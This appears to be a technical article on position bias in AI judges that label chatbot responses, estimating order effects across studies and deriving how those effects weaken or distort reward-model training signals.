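*LLMAdBench* (2026) compares eight judges on chatbot responses that contain advertising. After allowing for where the advertisements appeared, most judges favoured the response presented as Version B. Llama-4-Maverick favoured Version A, which fits its mild preference for the first position in *OSCAR*. GPT-5.4 was the only judge with no clear preference in either of the study's two conditions.

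The newest judges in these studies, which include Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, came out before the last months of 2026. Their results may not apply to later models. Two successive models from the same company can differ greatly, as the DeepSeek results show.

### The same judge can give different results

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (*BayesJudge*, 2026) tested three of Xu and colleagues' fifteen judges on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. They gave each judge a source text and two summaries, and told it to output only A, B or C, with C for a tie. They set the temperature to zero and ran every comparison in both orders.

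Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 pairs. It picked the second summary both times on 794 and the first both times on one. On the other 113, it switched between a winner and a tie. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 329 pairs, picking the second summary both times on 273 and the first both times on 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on 142 pairs, picking the second summary both times on 68 and the first both times on 38.

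Zhang and colleagues' position coefficient, β, is on a different scale from κ. Their model gives each of the three possible verdicts its own score. It adds β to the score for the response shown first and subtracts β from the score for the other, so the log-odds between the two responses shift by 2β. Their β estimate of −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5 is therefore equivalent to a κ of −4.70, and their estimate of −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini to a κ of −1.14. The quick estimate from GPT-4o-mini's contradictions, ½ ln(27/273), is −1.16, which confirms the conversion.

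| Judge | κ in Xu and colleagues | κ in another study | Other study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.08 | −0.22 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | −1.14 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.05 | −4.70 | Zhang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-chat | −2.40 | −0.12 | Liu and colleagues |

The two studies have similar results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini but very different ones for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 had practically no position preference in Xu and colleagues' test, but its κ of −4.70 in the other study means that the first of two equally good summaries would win about 1% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. The exact size is uncertain because only one contradiction favoured first place. The quick estimate of −3.3 would raise that 1% to about 3%, which is still a very strong preference for second place.

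Cai and colleagues provide a third result for Claude Haiku 4.5, using Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations with human votes. Of 21 judges, Haiku was among the five that changed their verdicts most often after a swap. This suggests that its strong preference on summaries is more typical than its near-zero κ on factual answers. The studies differed in both task and prompt, and they don't show which caused the difference in results.

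DeepSeek-chat shows the opposite pattern, with a large shift in Xu and colleagues' test and almost none in *OSCAR*. The two teams may have tested different versions of the model, since "deepseek-chat" does not refer to a particular one.

Even GPT-4o-mini is less predictable than the table suggests. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the model preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions, the opposite of what the other two studies found. The sample is small, and some of the first responses may have won because they were better. But the conflict is another reason to treat κ as a property of the judge, prompt and task together.

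The shift may also vary within a single test. At a temperature of zero, a judge with one fixed κ would produce contradictions in only one direction. GPT-4o-mini produced 27 in favour of the first position and 273 in favour of the second, so either its shift differed between pairs or its verdicts still varied at random. A fitted κ describes the judge's overall tendency, and some pairs will go against it.

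### An effect as small as those on ballots

Some order effects in AI judges are no larger than those in elections. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to rank responses from five models, shuffling them before every call. If order had no effect, the response in each position would have ranked first 20% of the time. Across 15,000 rankings, the actual share ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% by position, a spread of 4.5 percentage points. Earlier responses tended to rank very slightly higher.

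The spread is too large to be chance, since random variation in each share would typically be about a third of a point. It is similar to the spread in New York's 1998 primary for governor, where the vote share was 3.8 points higher in the best ballot position than in the worst.

An average like this can hide larger effects among close responses. GPT-5.2 ranked each set of five responses five times, with the responses shuffled each time, and the rankings mostly agreed on the winner. Their agreement was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In many sets, one response was probably good enough to win from any position. Those sets lower the average effect of order, as well-known candidates do in elections.

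### Close pairs are like contests that voters know little about

A pair of responses with a small quality gap is an AI judge's closest equivalent to a contest that voters know little about. The table applies σ(Δ + κ) to measured shifts. It shows how much the better response's win rate differs, in percentage points, between the position the judge favours and the other one. The columns show how often the better response would win without an order effect.

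| Size of κ | Wins 50% (Δ = 0) | Wins 73% (Δ = 1) | Wins 88% (Δ = 2) | Wins 98% (Δ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (local contests in New York) | 7 | 6 | 3 | less than 1 |
| 0.95 (GPT-5.1) | 44 | 36 | 21 | 4 |
| 1.36 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 59 | 50 | 31 | 6 |
| 2.40 (DeepSeek-chat, favouring second place) | 83 | 77 | 59 | 17 |

These figures come from the model, using Xu and colleagues' estimates for the three judges.

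Order sensitivity varies with the difficulty of the comparison, a finding Cai and colleagues attribute to a 2025 study by Lin Shi and colleagues. This does not necessarily mean that judges have a larger κ on difficult pairs, because even a fixed κ produces more contradictions among close pairs. To find out whether κ changes, researchers would have to estimate it separately for close and clear pairs.

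The mix of pairs also affects how much a judge's order bias changes the labels. If a developer compares a strong model's answers with those of a much weaker one, most quality gaps will be large and order will change few verdicts. Preference training often compares two answers that the same model wrote to the same prompt, and these are more likely to be close in quality. A judge that looks reliable on an easy benchmark could therefore still produce many labels that depend on order.

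### Capable judges can have large position shifts

Well-informed voters depend less on ballot order, but the measurements do not support a similar pattern among more capable AI judges.

In Xu and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 found every correct answer and had a κ of +1.36. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, found only half of them and had a κ of +0.35. Some weak judges also had a high κ, including DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which found 12% of the correct answers and had the highest κ of all. Among the fifteen judges, some with high scores strongly preferred the answer in first place, while others with high scores had almost no preference.

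*OSCAR* gives a cleaner comparison because Liu and colleagues estimate a judge's position preference separately from its sensitivity to quality, which is how strongly a given difference in quality affects its verdict. Llama-4-Scout and DeepSeek-chat had almost the same sensitivity, at 0.67 and 0.64, but Llama-4-Scout would pick the first of two equally good responses 14% of the time, and DeepSeek-chat 47%.

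Under this model, a judge can be capable and still have a position preference. A better judge notices differences that a weaker one misses, so Δ is larger for many pairs and order decides fewer of them. But κ need not be smaller. When a capable judge finds two responses equally good, its position shift affects the verdict as much as the same shift would in a weaker judge.

The direction of the effect also differs. The first name on a printed ballot usually has the advantage, whereas several AI judges strongly favour the second response. The studies here measured this preference but did not test what causes it.

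A developer therefore can't infer a judge's position shift from its general ability, or even from the same model's results on another task. Measuring the shift reliably requires running swapped comparisons with the prompt and the kind of responses planned for training.

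## What a reward model learns when the order is random

Many developers shuffle the responses before each call to the judge, as Sana and colleagues did. Shuffling stops any kind of response from being first more often than another, but it doesn't change how order affects the judge. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people who compared responses in random order chose the second one almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. A reward model trained on such labels isn't given the order, so it learns from a mixture of labels made in both orders. On average, these labels still favour the better response, but less strongly than they would if the judge had no position shift.

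### The average label moves towards a coin flip

Take a judge with a constant position shift κ, and let Δ be the quality gap between response A and response B. When A comes first, it wins with probability σ(Δ + κ). When A comes second, the shift works against it, and it wins with probability σ(Δ − κ). A coin flip makes the two orders equally likely, so A's average probability of winning is

p̄ = ½[σ(Δ + κ) + σ(Δ − κ)]

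If the responses are equally good, p̄ is exactly ½. Both terms increase with Δ, so p̄ is above ½ when A is better and below ½ when A is worse. With random order, the better response is therefore always more likely to win, however large κ is.

The average is still closer to ½ than it would be without an order effect. Suppose κ is 1.36, as Xu and colleagues estimated for Claude Opus 4.8, and A leads by a gap of 1. Without an order effect, A would win 73% of the time. With the order effect, it wins 91% of the time when shown first and 41% when shown second, which averages 66%. Being shown first raises A's win rate by 18 percentage points, while being shown second lowers it by 32, because a win rate already above ½ has less room to rise than to fall.

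For two responses of nearly equal quality, the loss has a simple formula. A small gap moves each of the two probabilities in proportion to the slope of σ at κ, which is σ(κ)[1 − σ(κ)]. Without an order effect, the slope would be ¼. The log-odds therefore shrink by the factor

4σ(κ)[1 − σ(κ)] = sech²(κ/2) ≈ 1 − κ²/4 when κ is small

where sech is the hyperbolic secant. A small order effect enters only as its square, so halving κ cuts the loss to about a quarter. The sign of κ makes no difference.

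| Size of κ | Signal lost near a tie | A gap of 1 becomes | A gap of 4 becomes | Labels needed to make up the loss near a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1% | 0.99 | 3.98 | 1.02 times as many |
| 0.95 (GPT-5.1) | 20% | 0.82 | 3.62 | 1.5 times |
| 1.36 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 35% | 0.67 | 3.30 | 2.4 times |
| 2.40 (DeepSeek-chat) | 70% | 0.33 | 2.38 | 11 times |

These figures are calculated from the model, not measured. The last column assumes one win-or-loss label per comparison. Random order adds almost no noise to a label for two nearly equal responses, because that label is already close to a coin flip. But a weaker signal takes more labels to detect against the same noise, and the number needed grows with the inverse square of the signal.

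The share of the signal lost near a tie also equals the square of D, *OSCAR*'s measure of order preference between equal responses. Llama-4-Scout, with a D of −0.71, would lose half. A judge that picks one position 60% of the time between equal responses has a D of 0.2 and would lose 4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably loses more than 4%, because its 60% is an average that includes pairs where one response is clearly better and position matters less.

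*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports a mild order effect. AI judges agreed with human labels 63.0% of the time when the response that people preferred came first, and 69.3% when it came second. Random order would give the midpoint, 66.2%. If every pair had the same quality gap, κ would be about −0.14, and removing the order effect would raise agreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Quality gaps vary in real pairs, which hides part of the shift, but the average loss can be very small even when agreement differs by six points between positions.

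### Hard verdicts lose the close pairs completely

The formula doesn't apply to hard verdicts given at a temperature of zero. In that case, a fixed κ determines the label only for pairs with a quality gap smaller than κ, and random order gives each response in those pairs an even chance of being preferred.

The number of arbitrary labels then grows in proportion to κ, not κ². But each involves a quality gap of at most κ, so the total quality that could be lost still grows roughly with κ². The reward model can also recover some of the information lost in close pairs. If it learns from clear pairs that accurate answers win, it can apply that to two answers that differ only slightly in accuracy.

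### Why one set of scores no longer fits exactly

A reward model gives each response one score. Cai and colleagues proved that averaging over the two presentation orders ranks every pair correctly, but that once three responses have all been compared with each other, the averaged probabilities generally don't match any set of Bradley–Terry scores.

Suppose A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, so A leads C by 2. With a κ of 1.36, the averaged log-odds are 0.67 for A against B, 0.67 for B against C, and 1.45 for A against C. If these were differences between scores, the first two would add up to the third. They add up to only about 1.35 because averaging shrinks wide gaps by a smaller proportion than narrow ones, so no set of scores can match all three log-odds.

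The misfit is small in this example. The best-fitting scores predict that A beats B 66.9% of the time instead of 66.2%, and that A beats C 80.4% of the time instead of 81.1%. With a κ of 2.40, the errors are still only 1.2 percentage points. Cai and colleagues also note that their result rules out an exact fit but still allows a good one, and that averaging can act much like a simple rescaling of the scores.

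Training data also rarely contains such triangles. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each response usually appears in just one comparison, so N responses have only N/2 labels. With one comparison per response, no three labels can directly contradict each other. The reward model still scores every response with the same function, so its scores are a compromise between narrow gaps that shrank a lot and wide gaps that shrank less.

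### Smaller rewards act like a larger KL penalty

Training can improve the policy as long as the reward ranks responses in order of their true quality. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved this in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. The policy that best balances such a reward against the KL penalty has a higher average true reward than the reference model, if the responses differ in quality and the reference model gives each of them a nonzero probability.

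How far the policy improves depends on the size of the rewards. The best policy under a KL penalty has a known form:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

The reward r and β affect the policy only through the ratio r/β. Shrinking every reward to 65% of its proper size therefore has the same effect as making β 54% larger, and multiplying β by 0.65 reverses it. Developers who try several values of β and keep the one that works best would make this correction without knowing that the judge had an order effect. The same holds for direct preference optimisation, where β links the labels' log-odds to the change in the policy.

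One value of β cannot correct rewards that have shrunk by different amounts on different prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had a κ of +0.05 on factual answers in one study and −4.70 on summaries in another.

If those two values applied within one training run, a quality gap of 1 would remain about 1 between factual answers but shrink to 0.04 between summaries. If the reference model were equally likely to write either of two responses, a policy trained with a β of 0.5 would choose the better factual answer 88% of the time, but the better summary only 52% of the time. To reach 88% for summaries, β would have to fall to about 0.02. With that β, the policy would follow even tiny differences in reward on factual prompts, including errors. The estimate of −4.70 is uncertain, but even a κ of −3.3 would reduce the gap between summaries to 0.16.

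Because the shrinkage is uneven, the policy improves most on the tasks where the judge is least sensitive to order, whether or not those tasks matter most to users.

### Experiments with random label errors

Experiments that corrupt labels at random provide the closest evidence, because no experiment described here isolates a random-order position shift and follows it into a reward model. An order effect starts as a one-sided error: a judge that favours the first response errs mainly when the better response is second. Nishimori and colleagues proved that, for a model that uses only the difference between two scores, one-sided errors are equivalent to errors that affect both positions equally. If a judge never errs when the better response is first and errs half the time when it is second, random order produces the same training objective as a 25% error rate in both positions.

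In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much random label error a reward model tolerates. They took human comparisons labelled on a seven-point scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and replaced some of the labels with random ones. They then measured the model's accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two collections of response pairs with known winners, where guessing scores about 0.5.

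| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

When half the labels were arbitrary, the reward model kept about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing on RewardBench. Only about 21% of all labels pointed the wrong way, because three of the seven possible labels favour the right response, so an arbitrary label can be right by luck. Near a tie, a judge with a κ of about 1.76, who would pick the first of two equal responses 85% of the time, would also halve the signal.

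The overall decline is clear, but individual scores are less reliable. RewardBench's reasoning score, for example, fell from 0.804 to 0.619 with half the labels replaced, then rose to 0.724 with three-quarters replaced.

Accuracy also misses part of the damage, because it depends only on which response scores higher. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the winner and loser in a random share of 160,800 human comparisons and measured the margin, which is how much higher the preferred response scores on average across test pairs. Swapping about 16% of labels halved the margin for a small reward model, while a larger one took about 33%. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 25% for nearly equal pairs. Swapping 10% of labels lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, although it changed which response scored higher on 11% of the test pairs.

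In Wu's results, random label swaps also raised the correlation between a response's length and its reward, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped, even though the swaps were unrelated to length. This may be because a simple cue like length is easier to learn from noisy labels than subtler signs of quality. If so, random order could make a reward model more dependent on superficial features even when position favours none of them.

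More data can make up for much of the noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions, yet the results followed the same scaling trend, with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory predicts this trend for noisy labels only with more comparisons. No amount of data helps if half the labels are reversed. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a Bradley–Terry reward model fell to random performance in that case. Random order could have this effect only if the judge ignored the responses and always chose the same position.

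### Order-driven errors fall mostly on close pairs

Random swaps flip labels at the same rate for every pair, whereas a position shift mainly changes verdicts between responses of similar quality. For nearly equal responses, swapping 17.5% of labels at random weakens the signal as much as a position shift of κ = 1.36. But when the better response would normally win 98% of the time, the random swaps reduce its win rate to 81%, while the position shift reduces it only to 96%. A position shift therefore leaves the reward model with much better evidence about large differences in quality than random swaps do.

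The evidence about small differences weakens more. Wu compared two ways of swapping 30% of the labels. Swapping those with the largest reward margins left the signal largely intact, while swapping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. In the small model, swapping the smallest-margin labels changed the preference on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random.

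Wu's test reversed the label on every close pair, which is worse than a position shift can do when the order is random. At worst, the shift would turn those labels into coin flips, and about half would still be right. But the result suggests that the share of wrong labels is a poor measure of the damage, since errors on close pairs can do more harm than the same number of errors on clear ones.

### When the same model wrote both responses

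In preference training, the two responses often come from the same model. Position bias might then seem harmless, because it can't favor one model over another. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*. They consider a judge's preference for its own writing a minor problem for AI feedback because the comparisons are always between answers from one model.

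They don't extend the argument to position. When they asked GPT-4 to compare travel posts and other texts, all written by Vicuna-7B, they still showed each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as draws.

The argument is partly right about position. If a model writes two independent responses to the same prompt and the software lists them in the order they were written, the first is no more likely than the second to be better, longer or more heavily formatted. That order is effectively random, even if nobody shuffled the responses. The position shift then weakens the labels without favouring any kind of response.

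Position can depend on content even when the same model wrote both responses. The software might put a draft before its revision, sort responses by length, or start with the one that scored higher in an earlier test. The judge's preference for a position could then favour revisions, long answers or responses that had scored higher before.

Label errors linked to content can lower accuracy much more than random errors. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports tests of direct preference optimisation on a small language model, Pythia-2.8B. Reversing 40% of the labels at random lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 57.0%. When the reversals depended on the responses' length, reversing 10% lowered it to 51.7%, barely better than guessing.

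## When order goes along with content, the effect becomes a preference

With random order, a position shift weakens the labels without favouring any trait. But if responses with some trait, such as headings or greater length, come first more often than their rivals, the shift can favour that trait. This may happen even with perfectly balanced order if some responses gain more from coming first than others. In both cases the reward model can learn a trait offset δ, an undeserved reward for the trait, measured in log-odds.

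### Unbalanced order

Suppose a judge compares formatted answers with equally good plain ones, and the formatted answer comes first in a share q of these comparisons. It wins with probability σ(κ) from first place and 1 − σ(κ) from second, so its average win rate is

p = qσ(κ) + (1 − q)[1 − σ(κ)] = ½ + (2q − 1)[σ(κ) − ½]

With balanced order, q is ½ and the last term disappears. If κ is 0.20 and q is 0.75, formatted answers win 52.5% of the time, although they are no better. The offset δ is the log-odds of that win rate, about 0.10. For small κ, δ is roughly (2q − 1)κ.

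Because the reward model's input includes the formatting but not the order, the scores that best fit these labels give formatted answers a lead of 0.10 over equally good plain ones. More labels of the same kind only make the estimate of that lead more precise. Comparisons between two formatted answers don't correct it either, because both answers receive the same bonus, which cancels out.

| Position shift κ | δ if the trait comes first in 55% of mixed pairs | 75% | 100% |
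|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 (GPT-5.1) | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 1.36 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 0.12 | 0.61 | 1.36 |
| −2.40 (DeepSeek-chat) | −0.17 | −0.89 | −2.40 |

These offsets come from the formula, not from measurements. The negative values mean that a judge favouring second place would penalise the trait.

When the responses differ in quality, the offset combines with the shrinkage that random order also causes. With a κ of 1.36 and a q of 0.75, a formatted answer with a true lead of 2 has a lead of 2.08 in the labels, because the offset makes up for the shrinkage. A plain answer with the same true lead has a lead of only 1.01, about half the true value.

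With hard verdicts at temperature zero, the error affects only pairs with a quality gap smaller than κ. If κ is 0.20, formatted answers win 75% of those pairs instead of 52.5%. If the quality gaps were normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 16% of pairs would be that close, and formatted answers would win 54% of all mixed pairs.

### How order comes to depend on content

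The simplest cause is a convention in the data pipeline, such as always listing the new model's response second. Cai and colleagues report that in the original display order of PandaLM, a benchmark with responses from five small language models, one model in each pair consistently comes first. To test the effect of such an order, they took verdicts from five order-sensitive judges on three benchmarks and kept only 5% of the comparisons with the responses swapped. A ranking method that ignored both the order and the judge's identity then became markedly worse at predicting human preferences, while methods that included a κ for each judge remained stable.

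It can be hard to tell from collected labels why one position did better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports human comparisons in which Response 2 won 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%, with no clear preference in the rest. Response 2 won 53.3% of the more than 7,000 tasks with a clear preference, or 0.13 in log-odds. Chance would typically move that share by only 0.6 percentage points.

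Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may have favoured whichever response they read last. When annotators rated the responses individually, Response 2 got the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. This fits the first explanation, but the annotators could see both responses while rating, so order could have affected the ratings too.

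A false preference requires both causes. If stronger models wrote more of the second responses but order had no effect, those responses would win more often because they were better. If annotators favoured the second response but both positions held the same mix of models, the errors would average out. When both causes are present, the stronger models win more often than their quality justifies, and a reward model can give too much weight to whatever distinguishes their writing, such as tone or length.

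Old labels can also determine the order in which a new judge sees the responses. *Flex-Judge* (2025) attributes judges' position preferences partly to training data that typically place the correct response at the beginning or end of the prompt. A similar problem arises if a developer's dataset stores the preferred response first and the developer sends the pairs to a new judge in that order. Responses with any trait that the earlier labellers liked then come first more often. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges against human verdicts, people chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons. If long responses came first that often among pairs that the new judge found equally good, a κ of 0.95 would add an offset of 0.18 in favour of length. The new judge would seem to confirm the old labellers' taste, but part of the agreement would come from the order.

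Software that chooses comparisons to save money can tie order to quality. Xu and colleagues built a rule that chooses which two answers to compare and which comes first, giving priority to comparisons with uncertain outcomes. If the judge favours the first answer, the outcome is most uncertain when the answer that seems slightly weaker comes first, so the rule tends to put that answer first. Xu and colleagues correct for this by including κ when they estimate quality, but a reward model trained only on the winners and losers would overrate the weaker answers.

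### Chance imbalance is small, unless one draw covers many pairs

A fair coin toss for each pair won't put formatted answers first exactly half the time. Over N mixed pairs, the imbalance 2q − 1 is typically about 1/√N, so the offset is about κ/√N. With 10,000 pairs and a κ of 0.20, the offset is about 0.002.

The ordinary sampling error of log-odds near an even split is about 2/√N, or 0.02 for the same 10,000 pairs. For win-or-loss labels, this figure already includes the random variation from order. That variation contributes exactly 2·tanh(κ/2)/√N, which stays below 2/√N however large κ is. A developer who shuffles every pair separately therefore has little reason to worry if the orders come out uneven by chance.

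If a single coin toss instead decides which of two models is Response 1 throughout the dataset, q is either 0 or 1, and the offset is −κ or +κ however many prompts the dataset contains. The draw is fair, but it happens only once, as with the California lottery that put George W. Bush first in eleven districts in 2000.

Shuffling by batch falls between these cases. If one coin toss sets the order for each of ten batches of 1,000 pairs, the typical offset is 0.20/√10, or about 0.06. That is three times the sampling error and about thirty times the offset from a separate toss for each of the 10,000 pairs.

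### Some responses may gain more from first place

So far, κ has been the same for every response. On ballots, incumbents gain more from first place than challengers do, and some responses could likewise gain more than others. The next result is derived from a more flexible model rather than measured.

Let response i gain κ_i when it comes first, and let response j gain κ_j when it comes first. With Δ as i's quality lead over j, the log-odds that i wins are

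- Δ + κ_i when i comes first
- Δ − κ_j when j comes first

Both-order labelling averages the two, which gives

Δ + (κ_i − κ_j)/2

If the gains are equal, only the quality gap remains. If they differ, half the difference between them also remains, even though each response came first exactly once.

Suppose formatted answers gain 0.3 from first place and plain ones gain 0.1. Between two equally good answers, the formatted one wins 57.4% of the time from first place and 47.5% from second. It averages 52.5%, an offset of (0.3 − 0.1)/2 = 0.10. Putting formatted answers first in 75% of comparisons with a constant κ of 0.20 would give the same offset. A developer who estimated the position shift from the swapped verdicts would find 0.20, the average of the two gains, but subtracting it would leave the 0.10 offset in the labels.

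The offset attaches to a trait only if the gain correlates with that trait. Gains that vary for unrelated reasons mostly act as noise. Cai and colleagues simulated judges whose position shift varied randomly from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of up to 1, although their method assumed that each judge's shift was constant. The rank correlation between the estimated and true human preferences fell only from 0.97 to 0.93.

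### Evidence that the gain varies

Several studies suggest that order matters more for some responses than for others, but they don't establish a trait offset. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found that language models tended to favour earlier options when all the options were good and later ones when they were poor. If each response had its own gain from being shown first, positive for good responses and negative for poor ones, both-order labelling would exaggerate the difference between a good response and a poor one. The reward would then be too large but still point in the right direction.

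The question the judge is asked also matters. In *PRIMEAPE*, the average preference for the first response was strongest when judges compared relevance (+0.20, where zero means no preference) and weakest when they compared naturalness (+0.06). *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports significant position bias on 24 of 29 questions for both of its judges, although one, GPT-4.1-mini, had no significant preference overall. This could mean that the effect changes direction between questions, but some first responses may have been better.

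Length has been studied for longer. *Split and Merge* (2023) grouped answers by length in steps of 800 characters and found that GPT-3.5 generally contradicted itself more often on longer ones. However, long answers may be harder to tell apart, and close pairs produce more contradictions even if κ stays the same. The result also comes from an old model.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on authorship. It reanalyses an experiment in which five language models chose between a human-written description and a model-written one, in both orders. Position decided between 8% and 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%. For Llama 3.1 70B, position decided 72% of the product comparisons that involved its own text, but only 26% of those that involved another model's text. On items where order made no difference, it chose its own text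 and other models' texts at nearly the same rate, so a difference in perceived quality doesn't obviously explain the gap.

Mixtral 8x22B showed the opposite pattern, with position deciding more of the comparisons that involved other models' texts. Across the four sets of results that allowed this test, position decided 42% of items involving the judge's own text and 41% of the others. Judges also varied between runs. GPT-3.5 chose the first film description 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another, for the same comparison on the same day. Żatuchin's results therefore show large differences between author–judge combinations, but no general tendency for order to matter more when judges assess their own writing.

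A more direct test would use pairs in which both responses have the trait or both lack it. The estimate from contradictory verdicts, ½ ln(F/S), equals the average of the two responses' gains from being shown first, and the quality gap still cancels out. If formatted answers gain 0.3 and plain ones gain 0.1, about 65% of contradictions between two formatted answers would favour whichever came first, compared with 55% between two plain ones.

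### What comparisons can reveal about position

Judging a pair in both orders separates a constant order effect κ from quality. Zhang and colleagues prove that judging a single pair in only one order can't separate them. A set of comparisons, each judged in one order, sometimes can, and Cai and colleagues give a general rule for when.

A loop is a chain of comparisons that starts and ends at the same response. Each step in the loop counts as +1 if it goes from the response in first place to its rival in second, and −1 if it goes the other way. If the comparisons connect all the responses, the data can separate κ from quality exactly when at least one loop has a nonzero total.

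Judging A against B in both orders makes a loop with a total of 2. Three comparisons with A before B, B before C and A before C make a loop with a total of 1, because the last step back to A counts as −1. Every loop with an odd number of steps has a nonzero total, since an odd number of ones and minus ones can't add up to zero. Even PandaLM's one-sided order therefore contains information about κ, because the benchmark compares every model with every other.

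The rule fails in the case that matters most for a trait offset. Suppose every comparison has a formatted answer first and a plain one second. A loop must then alternate between formatted and plain answers, so its steps cancel to zero. A judge with a κ of 0.20 and no preference for formatting would produce exactly the same verdicts as a judge that has no position shift but gives formatting a bonus of 0.20. Recording the order doesn't help, because it never varies separately from the formatting.

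Typical preference data contain even less information. If each response appears in just one comparison, there are no loops, so a developer has to either judge some pairs again in reverse order or make assumptions about quality. The order doesn't have to be perfectly balanced, though. In simulations where one member of each pair came first 75% of the time, Cai and colleagues' estimates of κ had a typical error of 0.04 with 20,000 AI verdicts. Methods that assumed no position shift were off by 0.68.

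### What comparisons can reveal about a trait

Xu and colleagues' proof that ordinary comparisons can't separate a taste for a trait from quality takes only a few steps. They give response a the quality θ_a and set x_a to 1 if it has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient c is the judge's bias towards the trait, and the first response wins with probability

σ(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ)

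Adding any number t to the quality of every response with the trait and subtracting t from c leaves all the predicted verdicts the same, because the two changes cancel in every comparison. For example, a judge that gives long answers an undeserved bonus of 1 has the same predicted verdicts as an unbiased judge facing long answers that are better by 1.

Xu and colleagues checked the proof on real verdicts. They measured, in nats, how much evidence the data held about c. Each nat makes one explanation about 2.7 times as likely relative to another. Across 48 sets of answers, the evidence was 0.0000 nats, and it was still zero when they increased the number of comparisons 26-fold. Any method meant to remove a length bias from such data relies on an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated.

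The paper's solution is paired rendering, which presents the same content in two versions, one terse and one elaborate. The analysis gives both versions the same quality, θ, which cancels when the judge compares them. The log-odds that the elaborate version wins from first place are c + κ, and swapping the versions separates c from κ. With 8 pieces of content, this design provided 10.8 nats of evidence about c, and with 40 it provided 172.7.

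Tests of this kind have found strong preferences. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate answer in every pair with equal content, and the markdown version in every pair that differed only in format. It penalised obvious filler, so it was responding to apparent substance and not just length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used 50 pairs, each containing a response and a longer version that added elaboration but no new facts. Three judges favoured the longer version, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44. They could also recognise quality, choosing a complete response over a truncated one in 88–100% of cases.

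Suppose the elaborate version gains κ_e from being shown first and the terse one gains κ_t. By the same derivation as before, judging both orders measures c + (κ_e − κ_t)/2. Paired rendering can therefore detect that a judge gives elaboration an extra reward, but it can't separate the part that comes from taste, c, from the part that comes from unequal gains.

### Order effect or taste?

An offset from unbalanced order is clearly an order effect. If the developer gives the same judge the same pairs in balanced order, the part of the trait's advantage that disappears was due to order. Any advantage that remains is harder to classify.

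*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the values that language models express in their choices, interprets order effects as a way of expressing indifference. A model that always picks option A when it has no preference looks inconsistent when the options are swapped, but averaging the two orders correctly records a tie. The study found that averaging described the models' preferences better, which supports this interpretation. If this interpretation is right, an unbalanced order is especially misleading, because it turns a judge's indifference to formatting into evidence that formatting is good.

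A judge's preference for a position can also look like a preference for certain model families. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) estimates that when a judge from the Gemma family saw responses in a single order, about 88% of its choices simply followed whichever response came first. This judge disagreed with a panel balanced across model families on 58.3% of comparisons, which could look like an extreme bias towards certain families if position were ignored.

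When answers gain unequally from first place, an order effect is hard to distinguish from a real preference. In the worked example, the formatted answer won 57.4% of the time from first place and 47.5% from second. A judge with a constant κ of 0.20 and a real preference of 0.10 for the formatted answer would produce the same rates. Comparisons between answers of the same kind could show that formatted answers are more sensitive to order, but they would not settle whether the judge really prefers them. The verdicts would be the same if a formatted answer gained 0.3 from first place and nothing from second, or if it gained 0.15 from first place, lost 0.15 from second, and was slightly better to begin with. Only the first description leaves an undeserved offset after averaging.

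The choice between them depends on what counts as the answer's quality when order plays no part, but a judge comparing two answers always sees them in some order. The same uncertainty applies to ordinary win rates. In the shuffled rankings by Sana and colleagues, the longer response won 53.7% of the implied comparisons, or 0.15 in log-odds. Longer responses may have been better, the judge may have liked length, or longer responses may have gained more from a good position.

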